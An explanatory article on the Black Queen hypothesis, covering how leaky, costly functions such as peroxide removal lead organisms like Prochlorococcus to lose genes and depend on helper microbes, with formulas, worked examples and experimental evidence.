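# The Black Queen hypothesis: how losing genes makes organisms dependent on their neighbours, and whether AI systems could follow

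## What the Black Queen hypothesis says

The Black Queen hypothesis is an idea in evolutionary biology about how organisms come to depend on one another by losing genes. Some of the things an organism does for itself also benefit its neighbours, because part of the product escapes. If the work takes a lot of energy or nutrients, a neighbour that loses the genes for it saves those resources and still gets the product. Its descendants can then outgrow those that still do the work, and the whole lineage may eventually be unable to survive without its neighbours. Morris, Lenski and Zinser (2012) proposed this for bacteria in *The Black Queen Hypothesis*, and most of the evidence still comes from microbes.

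The name comes from Hearts, a card game in which players try to finish with as few points as possible. The queen of spades is worth as many points as all the other cards combined, so everybody tries to avoid ending up with it, but somebody has to. The card stands for a biological task that a community needs but that takes a lot of resources to perform. The name also plays on the Red Queen hypothesis, which the biologist Leigh Van Valen put forward in 1973 and named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in the same place. It holds that species have to keep adapting because their rivals and parasites do. The Black Queen hypothesis instead concerns organisms that gain an advantage by giving up biological tasks.

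### Helpers, beneficiaries and leaky functions

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell usually uses as instructions for making a protein. Mutations sometimes disable or delete a gene, and a variant with such a mutation is called a loss-of-function mutant. Some of these mutants die, but others survive as long as something outside the cell makes up for what they lack. An auxotroph is an organism that cannot make some compound it needs and must take it up from its surroundings, whereas a prototroph makes all such compounds itself. *Pelagibacter ubique*, one of the most abundant bacteria in the sea, has lost the genes for turning sulphate into the form of sulphur that cells can build with, so it relies on a sulphur compound that drifting algae release.

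A function is leaky if the organism performing it cannot keep the whole benefit. For example, some bacteria secrete molecules that capture iron, and other species can use that iron. Other bacteria destroy a poison inside their own cells, which also cleans the surrounding water because more of the poison then seeps in. A product or service that others can use without having made it is a public good. An organism that still performs the function is a helper, and one that has lost it and relies on helpers is a beneficiary.

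Helpers do nothing for their neighbours' sake, so the term can mislead. *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities* describes them as passive, and Morris and colleagues suggest that they may be the unlucky lineages that were slowest to change. Helpers and beneficiaries need not be related, whereas the usual explanation for microbes that help others at a disadvantage to themselves is that the help benefits their kin. A beneficiary also need not harm its helper, which is why the 2012 paper expresses reservations about the word "cheater".

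Morris and colleagues rest the hypothesis on four conditions: the function is a burden to the organism that performs it, it is leaky, the community as a whole needs it, and only part of the community performs it. Nitrogen fixation, the conversion of nitrogen gas into ammonium that cells can use, is one of their candidates. It uses 16 molecules of ATP (the cell's energy currency) for each molecule of nitrogen. It leaks because ammonium is in balance with ammonia, which passes through cell membranes. The supply of fixed nitrogen limits the growth of whole communities in many environments, and nitrogen fixers make up less than 1 per cent of the cyanobacteria, the photosynthetic bacteria, in the oceans. The last condition is odd because the hypothesis also sets out to explain why only a few organisms perform a function, so the rarity of nitrogen fixers fits the hypothesis but isn't much of a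 test of it.

### When a mutant spreads

The 2012 paper reduces the question to a comparison of two quantities. The benefit of loss, B, is the proportional saving in whatever resource limits growth:

B = (Qₐ − Qₘ) / Qₐ

Here Qₐ is the amount of the limiting resource that an ancestral cell needs, and Qₘ is the amount that the loss-of-function mutant needs. The cost of loss, C, depends on how much of the function the mutant still gets, from itself and from its neighbours together. That total is the effective rate k:

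k = k₀ + Σ Nᵢ Lᵢ kᵢ

The term k₀ is the mutant's own remaining activity. The sum runs over every strain in the community: Nᵢ is the density of strain i, kᵢ is the rate at which each of its cells performs the function, and Lᵢ is its leakiness, the share of that activity that benefits others. If kₘ is the rate needed for growth at full speed, then for a mutant that cannot live alone

C = (kₘ − k) / kₘ

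for any k between zero and kₘ. A mutant spreads when B exceeds C. (Hamilton's rule, the standard formula for altruism among relatives, uses the same two letters differently: there B is the gain to the recipient and C the loss to the giver.)

In an invented example, iron limits growth, an ordinary cell needs 1,000,000 atoms of it, and a mutant without a certain detoxifying enzyme needs 970,000. The mutant's saving, B, is therefore 0.03. Growth at full speed requires detoxification at a rate of 100 units, and the mutant does none of it. Two helper strains live nearby. The first has 900 cells, each working at a rate of 0.5 and leaking a fifth of the benefit, which contributes 900 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 90 units. The second has 400 cells, each working at 0.4 and leaking a twentieth, which adds 8. The total, k, is 98 units, so the mutant's loss, C, is 0.02. The mutant spreads because it saves 3 per cent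 and loses only 2 per cent.

However, the mutant loses its advantage if the first strain drops only slightly, from 900 cells to 890, because k falls to 97 and C rises to 0.03. At 850 cells, C is 0.07 and the mutant declines. Whether the mutant spreads therefore depends on how many helpers remain. This is frequency-dependent selection, in which a variant's advantage changes with how common it is, and it can stop the loss before the last helper disappears.

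For a mutant that can grow a little without any help, the cost is smaller. If μₘ is the full growth rate and μ₀ the rate when k is zero, the general formula is

C = (kₘ − k)(μₘ − μ₀) / (μₘ kₘ)

so a mutant able to manage half speed alone would pay only 0.01 in the first version of the example.

Very small savings can matter if they last. For one enzyme missing from the ocean bacterium *Prochlorococcus*, Morris and colleagues put the saving, B, at about 0.2 per cent of the cell's iron. Assuming one doubling a day and no drawbacks to the loss, they calculated that a single mutant's descendants would make up 99 per cent of a world population of 10²⁵ cells in under 125 years. Each loss also lowers the cell's total requirement, which makes the next saving proportionally larger. A saving of 30,000 iron atoms is 3.75 per cent of the total for a cell that needs only 800,000. Helpers don't gain this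 growing advantage. Morris and colleagues compare their position to "shooting the moon", the risky strategy in Hearts of collecting every penalty card on purpose, and suggest that a helper for one function may be more likely to become the helper for others.

All this assumes that growth rises linearly with k, that the community is well mixed, and that a saving in the scarce resource produces a proportional gain in growth. A mutant can gain more than the last assumption implies. Koskiniemi, Sun and colleagues (2012), in *Selection-Driven Gene Loss in Bacteria*, estimated how much faster *Salmonella* should grow without making the proteins that various deletions removed. The deletions that helped did so by more than estimated. One likely reason is that some machinery takes more energy to run than to build. A deletion that stopped the flagellum, the bacterium's rotating tail, raised fitness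 by 3.2 per cent, and the team calculated that running flagella takes 4.5 per cent of a cell's energy.

The hypothesis more often has problems with C. Schakel, Fritts and colleagues (2025), in *Microbial cross-feeding stabilized by segregation of a dependent mutant from its independent ancestor*, tested nitrogen fixation directly. They grew a bacterium engineered to leak ammonium together with two strains of a second species, one that could fix nitrogen and one that could not. In shaken flasks, where all the cells had equal access to nutrients, the strain that could not fix nitrogen lost because there was too little ammonium. According to the team's model, at the measured rate of leakage the mutant would have needed a maximum growth rate eight times its ancestor's to persist. They thought an advantage of about 1.1 times was realistic.

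When Schakel and colleagues partly separated the two strains in space but left the mutant within reach of the ammonium, the mutant survived without any growth advantage. The condition B > C therefore applies to well-mixed communities, and a dependent mutant with space away from its ancestor can persist without meeting it.

### Three routes to gene loss

Comparing genomes can reveal that a lineage has lost a gene, but much less about why. There are three main explanations.

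The Black Queen hypothesis requires that selection favour losing a gene because the loss saves resources. Mutants without the gene grow faster than their relatives and replace them, while neighbours limit the harm from the loss. Selection can also remove a gene that drains resources when no neighbours are involved, if the environment no longer makes its function necessary.

Genetic drift is change in gene frequencies by chance, and it can spread a gene loss through a population even when the loss is harmful. Its strength depends on the effective population size, Nₑ, which is roughly the size of an idealised population in which chance would matter as much as it does in the real one. Martínez-Cano, Reyes-Prieto and colleagues (2015) give the usual rule of thumb in *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes*. Selection decides a variant's fate when Nₑ × s is above 1, where s is the size of the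 variant's advantage or disadvantage, and drift decides it when the product is below 1. If a mutation reduces its carrier's fitness by 0.2 per cent, selection has almost no effect on it in an effective population of 100 but a strong effect in one of a million. Bacteria that live inside insects pass between hosts in small numbers, and drift is the standard explanation for much of their gene loss.

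The third route is decay. Once an organism no longer needs a gene, mutations that damage the gene do no harm, so selection stops removing them and they accumulate. This can happen even if losing the gene saves the organism no resources. Unlike the drift just described, decay can occur in very large populations, because selection doesn't protect a useless gene.

When the community provides a vitamin, an organism may lose the gene for making it because the gene used a lot of resources, because the population was small, or because selection no longer maintained it. The organism ends up equally dependent in each case, so finding a beneficiary living beside its helper is not enough to show that the Black Queen process caused the dependence.

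### Telling the routes apart

Laboratory populations give the clearest evidence on whether drift causes gene loss, because researchers can vary the strength of drift and repeat the experiment. In *Repeated, Selection-Driven Genome Reduction of Accessory Genes in Experimental Populations*, Lee and Marx (2012) kept 32 large populations of a leaf-dwelling bacterium on one or two simple foods for 1,500 generations. Eighty per cent of the populations lost DNA from the same region, in some cases a tenth of the genome. The researchers also made drift as strong as possible in ten other lines by passing each through a single cell at every transfer. None of these lost the region, whereas if drift had been responsible, they should have lost it more often than the large populations.

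Lee and Marx then made the same kinds of deletion in the original strain. Nearly all raised its fitness in the conditions where the deletions had evolved, by up to 15 per cent. Two deletions of equal length had different effects, so the gain came from losing particular genes and not from having less DNA to copy. The larger deletions also lowered resistance to an antibiotic and to arsenate. The experiment is strong evidence of selection for gene loss, but not for the Black Queen hypothesis, because no helper was supplying what the bacteria had lost.

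Rebuilding a deletion and growing the resulting strain in competition with its ancestor is probably the best single test of whether the deletion is beneficial, but it can miss some that are. Koskiniemi and colleagues rebuilt six deletions that had arisen over 1,000 generations in *Salmonella*, and only two raised fitness on their own. The team argued that the other four must have been useful in combination with other mutations, since a neutral or harmful deletion had almost no chance of taking over the population in that time.

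The loss of the same function in several populations also points to selection. Twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* all lost the ability to use the sugar ribose, and the loss gave them a competitive advantage of about 1 per cent. But Lee and Marx point out that the lost stretch of DNA was also unusually prone to deletion, so a high mutation rate accounts for part of the pattern.

Decay from disuse tends to come late, differ between populations and speed up with the mutation rate. Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, looked for these signs in the same twelve *E. coli* populations, which had lived on glucose for decades. Earlier work had found that the bacteria quickly got worse at using other foods, apparently because selection for growth on glucose came at the expense of those abilities. But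 that work measured respiration, and by that measure the bacteria had also got worse at using glucose, which was plainly false. When measured by growth rate at 20,000 generations, the populations had improved on other foods in 165 cases and declined in 99. Declines did not outnumber gains until the 50,000-generation measurements, and they were concentrated in populations whose faulty DNA repair had raised their mutation rate about a hundredfold. Most of the lost abilities seem to have decayed from disuse, though ribose use is one of the exceptions.

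*Laboratory evolution drives continued genome degradation in the facultative tsetse symbiont Sodalis glossinidius* (Pescod, Haines and colleagues, 2026) describes a tsetse-fly bacterium after ten years in laboratory culture. Compared with a strain from the same fly colony, it had lost a block of 31 genes, including one for making vitamin B1. The study examined only one line and did not test fitness, so any of the three routes could be responsible for the loss.

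To support the Black Queen hypothesis specifically, a researcher needs to show that the mutant does better than its ancestor when helpers are present and worse when they are absent. Few studies have shown this with mutants that arose spontaneously. Schakel and colleagues note that most have used engineered mutants.

Evidence about gene losses in the distant past is only indirect. *Bacterial intra-species gene loss occurs in a largely clocklike manner* reports that most losses within bacterial species accumulate steadily with time and affect genes that selection had only weakly preserved. This is a reason to doubt special explanations for a particular missing gene, unless the gene was well conserved before it was lost.

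The routes are hardest to separate in *Prochlorococcus*, the most abundant photosynthetic organism on Earth. Morris and colleagues reasoned that its population is so large that selection almost certainly shrank its genome. Sun and Blanchard (2014), in *Strong Genome-Wide Selection Early in the Evolution of Prochlorococcus*, also linked the early loss of many genes to strong selection. Zhang, Hellweger and Luo (2024), in *Genome reduction occurred in early Prochlorococcus with an unusually low effective population size*, object that the effective population size matters, not the number of cells. The effective population of one major living group is about 17 million, a tenth of that of some marine bacteria with larger genomes, and most of the shrinkage happened during the ice ages known as Snowball Earth. In the branch that lost the genes, they found an excess of mutations that swap one amino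 acid for a chemically different one. Such changes are usually harmful, and in their simulations the excess appeared only when the effective population fell to between 10,000 and 100,000, or lower. They conclude that drift was the main force.

That is a serious challenge to the argument from numbers, but it concerns the genome as a whole. Even in an effective population of 10,000, a deletion with a net advantage of 0.2 per cent has an Nₑ × s of 20, which by the rule of thumb above is easily enough for selection to outweigh drift. Drift could have removed most of what *Prochlorococcus* lost while selection removed a few burdensome genes, so each claim that selection removed a particular function needs its own evidence.

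## Catalase loss in the ocean bacterium Prochlorococcus

The Black Queen hypothesis grew out of research on hydrogen peroxide, a poison that forms when sunlight falls on seawater. Most cultured oxygen-using microbes break peroxide down with the enzyme catalase. *Prochlorococcus* has no catalase and survives near the surface because other organisms keep the peroxide concentration low. Experiments have firmly established this dependence, but it is much less certain how *Prochlorococcus* lost the catalase gene, because the loss probably happened hundreds of millions of years ago.

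*Prochlorococcus* cells are 0.5 to 0.7 thousandths of a millimetre across, according to *Prochlorococcus marinus responses to light and oxygen*. They live between about 40° north and 40° south, from the surface down to 300 metres, and a millilitre of water can contain more than 100,000 of them. Zhang and colleagues estimate that they account for about 10 per cent of the sea's net primary production, which is the organic matter that photosynthetic organisms make and don't use up themselves. Nutrients are scarce in these waters, and a small cell with a small genome needs less of them. Some lineages grow best in the bright light near the surface and others in the dim light further down. Their closest relative, *Synechococcus*, is a slightly larger cyanobacterium that lives in many of the same places.

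### How peroxide forms and why its removal leaks

Seawater contains dissolved organic matter. When this material absorbs sunlight, it can pass an electron to dissolved oxygen, as Schneider, Roe and colleagues (2016) explain in *Species-Level Variability in Extracellular Production Rates of Reactive Oxygen Species by Diatoms*. The result is superoxide, an oxygen molecule with an extra electron. Superoxide then turns into hydrogen peroxide, H₂O₂, for instance when two superoxide molecules react with each other. Rain adds more. Peroxide that gets into a cell can damage its DNA, proteins and membranes. Catalase turns it into water and oxygen:

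2 H₂O₂ → 2 H₂O + O₂

Peroxide removal is leaky because peroxide crosses cell membranes about as easily as water does, so a cell that removes it from its own interior also draws it out of the surrounding water. Peroxide is also less reactive than many related molecules, as Omar, Prášil and colleagues (2022) point out in *Diffusional Interactions among Marine Phytoplankton and Bacterioplankton*, so it can spread from cell to cell.

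### Evidence that an ancestor had the gene

The missing gene, *katG*, encodes a large, iron-containing form of catalase. In a 2012 paper, Morris and colleagues compared the enzyme's family tree with that of the cyanobacteria. None of the *Prochlorococcus* genomes sequenced by then contained *katG*, but most *Synechococcus* genomes did. All the marine *Synechococcus* versions of the enzyme sat together on one branch, as expected if they descended from a single version in a common ancestor. The simplest explanation is that the shared ancestor of *Synechococcus* and *Prochlorococcus* had the gene, and that several lineages later lost it, including all of *Prochlorococcus*.

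However, bacteria also pick up genes from unrelated organisms, and *katG* has often moved between lineages. An early *Synechococcus* could have acquired it after the two groups separated, in which case *Prochlorococcus* never had it. The family tree makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Morris and colleagues also saw frequent gene transfer as evidence for their view. *Prochlorococcus* strains carry many genes that occur in only one isolate, so they evidently take up foreign DNA. If *katG* were useful to them, at least one strain would probably have regained it.

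### The 2011 experiments

Before anyone had proposed the hypothesis, researchers knew that *Prochlorococcus* often fails to grow in dilute laboratory cultures unless certain other bacteria are present. In *Dependence of the Cyanobacterium Prochlorococcus on Hydrogen Peroxide Scavenging Microbes for Growth*, Morris, Johnson and colleagues (2011) tested whether peroxide was the reason. Their helper bacterium was EZ55, a marine *Alteromonas* strain that feeds on organic matter and has catalase.

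The team put about 100 *Prochlorococcus* cells in each millilitre of a seawater medium. Heat sterilisation had left the medium with 0.2 micromolar (µM) of peroxide, or about 7 millionths of a gram per litre. On their own the cells grew very poorly. When EZ55 was already in the medium, average exposure to peroxide fell below 0.02 µM and *Prochlorococcus* grew well. It also grew well in medium that EZ55 had occupied for 24 hours and from which the team had then filtered out all the EZ55 cells. But when the team restored the peroxide in this filtered medium to 0.2 µM, the benefit disappeared.

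If EZ55 had helped mainly by releasing a nutrient, the nutrient would still have been there after the team added the peroxide back. The team also found no significant difference in acidity, oxygen, bicarbonate or dissolved organic carbon between cultures with and without EZ55 during the first week.

They then tested whether *Prochlorococcus* could survive without a helper if peroxide stayed low. They grew about 100,000 cells per millilitre, a realistic density for the sea, and added a chemical buffer that produces about 0.4 µM of peroxide a day in bright light. The population collapsed when alone but survived with EZ55. It also survived alone with a different buffer that produces much less peroxide. Together with the restored-peroxide result, this is strong evidence that helpers benefit dilute cultures mostly by removing peroxide.

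*Prochlorococcus* can still remove some hydrogen peroxide. A strain that could not grow alone from 100 cells per millilitre grew when researchers added 100,000 cells of a second *Prochlorococcus* strain. Each cell removes very little peroxide, but a dense enough population can lower the concentration to a tolerable level.

The results for catalase itself were less clear. When the team disabled the catalase gene in three species of helper, all three lost the ability to help on agar plates. In liquid, however, the EZ55 mutant and a *Vibrio* mutant still helped *Prochlorococcus* and removed peroxide almost as well as before, presumably with other enzymes. The third mutant failed to help in liquid, but it also raised the peroxide above the level in sterile medium, for unknown reasons, so its failure is weak evidence about the effect of losing catalase alone.

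Purified catalase from cow's liver gave some protection, but clearly less than live bacteria did. Light inactivates the enzyme, and adding catalase destroyed by heat killed more *Prochlorococcus* than adding nothing, so its breakdown products may be toxic. Because of these problems, the team turned to adding and removing peroxide directly. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that peroxide removal is the leaky function than that catalase is the only enzyme responsible.

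### Seawater without its microbes

Morris and colleagues tested whether seawater could become lethal to *Prochlorococcus* without helper microbes. They collected surface water at 11 open-ocean stations in the Atlantic and Pacific. Each sample contained about 0.1 µM of peroxide and a normal population of *Prochlorococcus*. The team filtered out the microbes and left the water on deck for 24 hours, either in sunlight or in the dark. Peroxide did not change significantly in the dark. In sunlight it rose to an average of 0.8 µM, though levels varied widely between stations (standard deviation 0.6 µM).

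In separate laboratory tests, 0.8 µM peroxide killed strains from all three surface-layer lineages. More than 99 per cent of one strain's cells disappeared within 48 hours. After a larger dose, electron microscopy showed holes in the outer layers of many of the remaining cells. With a realistic number of EZ55 cells present, the strains tolerated at least ten times as much peroxide.

The sunlight test represents a worst case because the water stayed under near-surface light all day, whereas currents in the sea carry cells up and down. But even half the average build-up would be dangerous to *Prochlorococcus*, since a dose of 0.4 µM caused heavy losses within two days.

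### Rival phytoplankton as helpers

In the original account, the helpers were bacteria that feed on organic matter. These bacteria may benefit too, because living and dying *Prochlorococcus* cells release food for them. In *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress*, Calfee, Bowden and Zinser (2025) tested whether photosynthetic competitors also protect *Prochlorococcus*. They used several very small algae and two strains of *Synechococcus* that have catalase.

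To imitate heavy rain, researchers exposed *Prochlorococcus* to 350 nanomolar peroxide. Cultures grown alone shrank to 1 per cent of their original size, but the survivors began to grow again by the sixth day, although the peroxide had hardly declined. Adding *Synechococcus* at a realistic density made the losses about ten times smaller, while EZ55 prevented them by removing all detectable peroxide within a day.

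The team also imitated a sunny day by adding 0.8 µM peroxide in steps over the daylight hours. More than 99.9 per cent of *Prochlorococcus* cells grown alone died, compared with about 90 per cent of those grown with *Synechococcus*. The small algae gave similar protection in a test with slightly less peroxide, but heat-killed algae gave none.

*Synechococcus* only partly protected *Prochlorococcus* because it took days to clear the hydrogen peroxide from the water, and most of the damage had happened by then. When Calfee and colleagues exposed *Prochlorococcus* to 0.4 µM hydrogen peroxide and then removed the peroxide with another chemical, 60 per cent of the cells survived 12 hours of exposure, 30 per cent survived 24 hours and 6 per cent survived 48 hours. At 0.6 µM, 12 hours of exposure killed 99 per cent.

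McCullough, Bowden and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of the coupled dynamics of marine microbes and reactive oxygen species*, described this race between damage and removal with two equations:

dP/dt = μP − κPH

dH/dt = S − δH − φPH

P is the density of cells and H is the concentration of peroxide. Cells multiply at rate μ, and κ measures how deadly peroxide is to them, so the population shrinks whenever κH is larger than μ. Peroxide enters at rate S and breaks down without cells at rate δ, while φ is the rate at which each cell removes it. The team fitted the equations to the laboratory data from the 2025 study. After a dose of 0.4 µM, they estimated φ for *Prochlorococcus* at practically zero, whereas the small algae and EZ55 appeared to remove peroxide faster than without the dose. The model describes the same data more exactly, so it is not independent confirmation.

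Nobody knows how much of the peroxide in the sea each group removes. Calfee and colleagues estimated the shares by multiplying removal rates per cell by typical cell densities. If all the bacteria that feed on organic matter removed peroxide as fast as EZ55 does, their share would be about 89 per cent. If only a tenth of them did, *Synechococcus* and the algae together would remove slightly more than half. Both estimates assume that every *Synechococcus* cell has catalase, but several marine strains lack it.

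*Pelagibacter*, a very abundant bacterium that also relies on algae for sulphur, has no catalase either. It and *Prochlorococcus* make up at least half of the microbes in some surface waters, so a minority of the microbes there must protect the rest from hydrogen peroxide. This fits the prediction that a leaky function will become rare without vanishing.

### Whether the helper does anything else

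Lu, Plummer and colleagues (2026), in *Vesicle-associated exudates from Alteromonas enhance growth and survival of Prochlorococcus*, found that EZ55 also helps *Prochlorococcus* in dense cultures. Without EZ55, these cultures stopped growing earlier and died sooner. Removing peroxide can't explain this, because at high densities *Prochlorococcus* lowers peroxide below the detectable level by itself.

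The team grew *Prochlorococcus* in several kinds of used medium. It reached a lower maximum density in medium where other *Prochlorococcus* had grown, which suggests that the cells release something harmful to themselves. Treating this medium with EZ55 removed the effect. The team has not identified the harmful substance or the part of the EZ55 secretions that counteracts it.

They then separated the secretions by size and added them to dilute cultures, which on their own showed no growth for 25 days. The fraction with the largest molecules helped most, and boiling destroyed most of its effect, as expected if proteins were responsible. This fraction also contained vesicles, tiny membrane-wrapped packages that bacteria shed. Purified vesicles shortened the delay before growth began but did not raise the maximum density. Live EZ55 produced faster growth and longer survival.

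Some of this help may be peroxide removal, because the large-molecule fraction contained enzymes that destroy peroxide. In 2011 the team found no such activity in the filtered medium, but in 2026 Lu and colleagues fed EZ55 glucose and concentrated its secretions about a hundredfold before measuring them. The new results do not overturn the earlier ones, which concerned dilute cultures, but they show that EZ55 can also help *Prochlorococcus* in ways other than removing peroxide.

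It is hard to tell how much the additional help matters in nature. The dense cultures held 10 to 100 million cells per millilitre, at least a hundred times the usual maximum in the sea, and the standard medium was far richer in nutrients than the open ocean. Stained secretions stuck to *Prochlorococcus* cells, and Lu and colleagues suggest that vesicles might attach to some kinds of cell more than others. The benefit would then go only to cells with suitable surfaces, so it would no longer be a public good, whereas removing peroxide improves the water for every cell in it.

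### How fast a mutant could spread

In 2011, Morris and colleagues calculated that a mutant without catalase could take over the world's *Prochlorococcus* in under 125 years. They started by estimating how much iron the enzyme used. No living *Prochlorococcus* has the catalase gene, *katG*, so they used figures from other bacteria. An *E. coli* cell contains about 1,270 copies of an average protein. A *Prochlorococcus* cell has about one-seventeenth of the volume, so they assumed it would contain 75 copies of catalase. Each copy holds 4 iron atoms, so losing the enzyme would save 300 atoms, or about 0.2 per cent of the iron in the cell. The estimated savings in phosphorus and nitrogen were smaller, at 0.14 and 0.05 per cent.

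The benefit of loss, B, is therefore 0.002. A population that doubles once a day grows at a rate of ln 2, or about 0.693 per day. If the saving in iron produces an equal proportional gain in growth, the mutant's advantage is

0.002 × 0.693 ≈ 0.0014 per day

For the size of the population, Morris and colleagues assumed 10,000 cells per millilitre in the top 10 metres of water over a quarter of the Earth's surface, which comes to about 10²⁵ cells. The mutant starts as one cell among 10²⁵ and has to reach a ratio of 99 to 1. Its ratio to the other cells grows exponentially, so the time needed is

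t = ln(99 × 10²⁵) / 0.00139 ≈ 44,800 days ≈ 123 years

The mutant would be almost undetectable for most of that time, making up only about 0.1 per cent of the population after a century. Nearly all of its rise would come in the remaining 23 years.

The calculation unrealistically assumes a constant, evenly mixed world population and iron-limited growth everywhere. *The Evolution of Bacterial Genome Architecture* reports an effective population size for *Prochlorococcus* of 1.5 billion, about a hundred times the figure from Zhang and colleagues but far below 10²⁵, and suggests that population crashes and the spread of successful strains could explain the gap. A mutant would also need time to travel between oceans. If the guess about the number of enzyme copies made the estimated saving ten times too large, the takeover would need about 1,230 years, which is still very short in evolutionary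 terms.

The calculation leaves out the risk that the single starting mutant dies out by chance while it is rare. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives the standard approximation for the chance that a new mutant's descendants take over, which is 2s divided by the variance in the number of offspring, where s is the mutant's advantage. With s at 0.002 and a variance of 1, about 249 out of 250 such mutants would disappear. This would hardly matter in a population of 10²⁵. At the modern mutation rate that Zhang and colleagues cite, 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per DNA site per generation, any particular single-letter change would arise more than 10¹⁵ times a day. Many mutants would survive, and they would take over sooner than a single one could.

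The assumption that losing catalase did no harm is a more serious problem. *Resource competition modeling suggests hydrogen peroxide determines competitive outcomes among oligotrophic cyanobacteria*, a 2026 study, finds that about 0.08 µM of peroxide may be enough to remove *Prochlorococcus*'s competitive advantage over *Synechococcus*, even though it would kill few cells. The 2011 team measured levels mostly between 0.075 and 0.15 µM in the surface layer of the Pacific. Laboratory cultures showed little effect at these concentrations, but a 0.2 per cent reduction in growth would cancel the whole benefit, and a few replicate cultures could hardly reveal so small a difference. The calculation is therefore best read as showing that a very small net advantage would have been enough, and it leaves open whether there was one.

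### What remains inference about the past

The strain MIT9313 belongs to the earliest-branching lineage of *Prochlorococcus*, which lives in deeper water where peroxide is scarce, yet it tolerates peroxide better than the surface lineages do. It was the only strain in the 2011 tests that could grow alone at 0.8 µM peroxide. None of the strains lowered the concentration much within a day, so MIT9313 did not survive by removing the peroxide. A thicker cell wall may protect it, or a protein that binds iron, which would otherwise turn peroxide into something more destructive. Very dilute cultures of *Prochlorococcus* still grew better with EZ55 than without it, including those of MIT9313, at least in dim light.

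So the lineages exposed to the most peroxide tolerate it least. In 2011 Morris and colleagues argued that this is because helper microbes at the surface were already removing peroxide when *Prochlorococcus* moved up from deeper water, so it no longer needed its own defences. That is plausible, but MIT9313 has no *katG* either. If the gene was lost only once, that happened before this lineage split off, and the surface lineages lost their remaining tolerance later, possibly for a different reason.

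The order of events also affects the dispute over genetic drift. Zhang and colleagues place the main shrinking of the genome, and their evidence for a very small population, after the MIT9313 lineage branched off. Drift at that stage could have contributed to the later loss of tolerance, but it can't explain an earlier loss of *katG*. Sun and Blanchard, who favour selection, place the main shrinking soon after *Prochlorococcus* and *Synechococcus* separated. Neither study shows why *katG* was lost.

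If the loss was early, *Prochlorococcus* may have lost catalase without any helpers. If the ancestor of all *Prochlorococcus* lived in deep water, it may have encountered little peroxide because little sunlight reached it. The catalase gene could then have decayed from disuse, or selection could have favoured its loss because that saved iron. Dependence would have begun only when the descendants moved towards the surface, where helpers would have allowed them to live without catalase.

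Losing catalase may have had advantages besides saving iron. Morris and colleagues noted that catalase in skin cells produces another reactive form of oxygen under ultraviolet light. If bacterial catalase does the same, the enzyme might have harmed even cells with plenty of iron near the surface. They proposed adding a working catalase gene to *Prochlorococcus* and measuring whether it helps or harms the cells under surface conditions, but in 2011 the genetic tools for this were not good enough. The test would measure the enzyme's effect on modern cells, which may differ from its effect on the ancestor that lost it. Researchers have since run competitions between cells with and without catalase in *E. coli*, whose genes are much easier to alter.

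## Why gene loss stops before every helper is gone

The Black Queen hypothesis predicts that a mutant that drops a burdensome gene will stop spreading before the gene disappears from the population, because the mutant depends on the cells it replaces. Researchers were able to watch this happen with catalase in *E. coli*, using mutants that arose spontaneously.

### Helpers and beneficiaries in one flask

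Morris, Papoulis and Lenski (2014), in *Coexistence of evolving bacteria stabilized by a shared Black Queen function*, started with an *E. coli* strain that lacked its own defences against peroxide. They gave it the catalase gene *katG* on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA separate from the chromosome. When a cell divides, one daughter sometimes receives no plasmid, so beneficiaries appeared on their own. Some populations evolved without peroxide, while others grew under strong light that kept producing it. Morris describes about 150 daily transfers to fresh medium, or 1,200 generations, in a blog post about the experiment.

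Without peroxide, cells that had lost the plasmid outcompeted those that kept it, because making the enzyme was a heavy burden and brought no benefit. With peroxide, both types were still present after 1,200 generations in all three replicate populations. The plasmid-free cells could barely survive under the lights on their own and never became independent. Both types lived on the same food, and in that situation the faster-growing type normally outcompetes the other.

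Over that many generations, even a small constant advantage would have led one type to displace the other. An advantage of 1 per cent per generation changes the ratio between two types about 150,000-fold in 1,200 generations. The advantage therefore probably shifted from one type to the other as their shares of the population changed.

The beneficiaries were evidently old lineages that had competed successfully with the helpers. Plasmid carriers keep producing plasmid-free daughters, which could keep a losing type in the flask indefinitely, but daughters that had only recently split off from the helpers would have carried the helpers' mutations. Instead, all the helper lines had mutations in the same two genes, and all the beneficiary lines had mutations in two other genes.

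The shares of the two types rose and fell as useful mutations arose in one or the other. As the helpers evolved, carrying the plasmid became less of a disadvantage, yet they removed peroxide faster than their ancestor had. They could hardly become stingier, because a cell that removes peroxide cannot stop its neighbours from benefiting. In 2012, Morris and colleagues had expected stinginess to be a problem mainly for products whose release a cell can control, such as those it pumps out. Helpers that make such products would probably need something in return to keep up with stingier rivals.

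The experiment shows that helpers and beneficiaries can persist together, but the setup was artificial because a plasmid is much easier to lose than a gene in the chromosome.

### Calculating the stopping point

According to the 2012 formulas, a mutant spreads while its saving, B, exceeds its loss, C. If a mutant lives only with its ancestor, it should spread until the remaining ancestors supply just enough for both to grow equally fast. The following numerical example assumes that growth rises linearly with supply, the community is well mixed, the mutant cannot live alone, all helpers are alike and the total number of cells stays the same.

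Let R be the supply that a community made up entirely of helpers would provide, divided by the supply that a beneficiary needs for growth at full speed. If h is the share of helpers, the actual supply is Rh times the need. The beneficiary's loss is the part of the need that goes unmet:

C = 1 − Rh

for any Rh up to 1, beyond which C is zero. Beneficiaries gain ground while B is larger than 1 − Rh, so the loss stops at

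h = (1 − B) / R

With B = 0.02 and R = 10, h is 0.098, so helpers settle near 10 per cent of the population. If they make up 12 per cent, beneficiaries get all they need and grow 2 per cent faster than helpers. If they make up 9 per cent, beneficiaries save 2 per cent by not helping but lose 10 per cent because they get too little help, so the helpers' share rises again.

The result depends far more on R than on B. Doubling B to 0.04 lowers the helpers' share only from 9.8 to 9.6 per cent, but helpers make up 49 per cent of the community if R is 2 and just under 1 per cent if R is 100. A function can become very rare simply because each helper supplies many neighbours.

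If R is below 1 − B, gene loss never starts. At R = 0.9, the first mutant in a community of helpers would give up 10 per cent of its growth to save 2 per cent. Something similar happened in Schakel and colleagues' shaken flasks, where too little ammonium escaped for the dependent mutant to compete.

By the same formula, the lighter burden of the 2014 helpers lowers B, which raises the share of helpers, but their faster peroxide removal raises R, which lowers that share.

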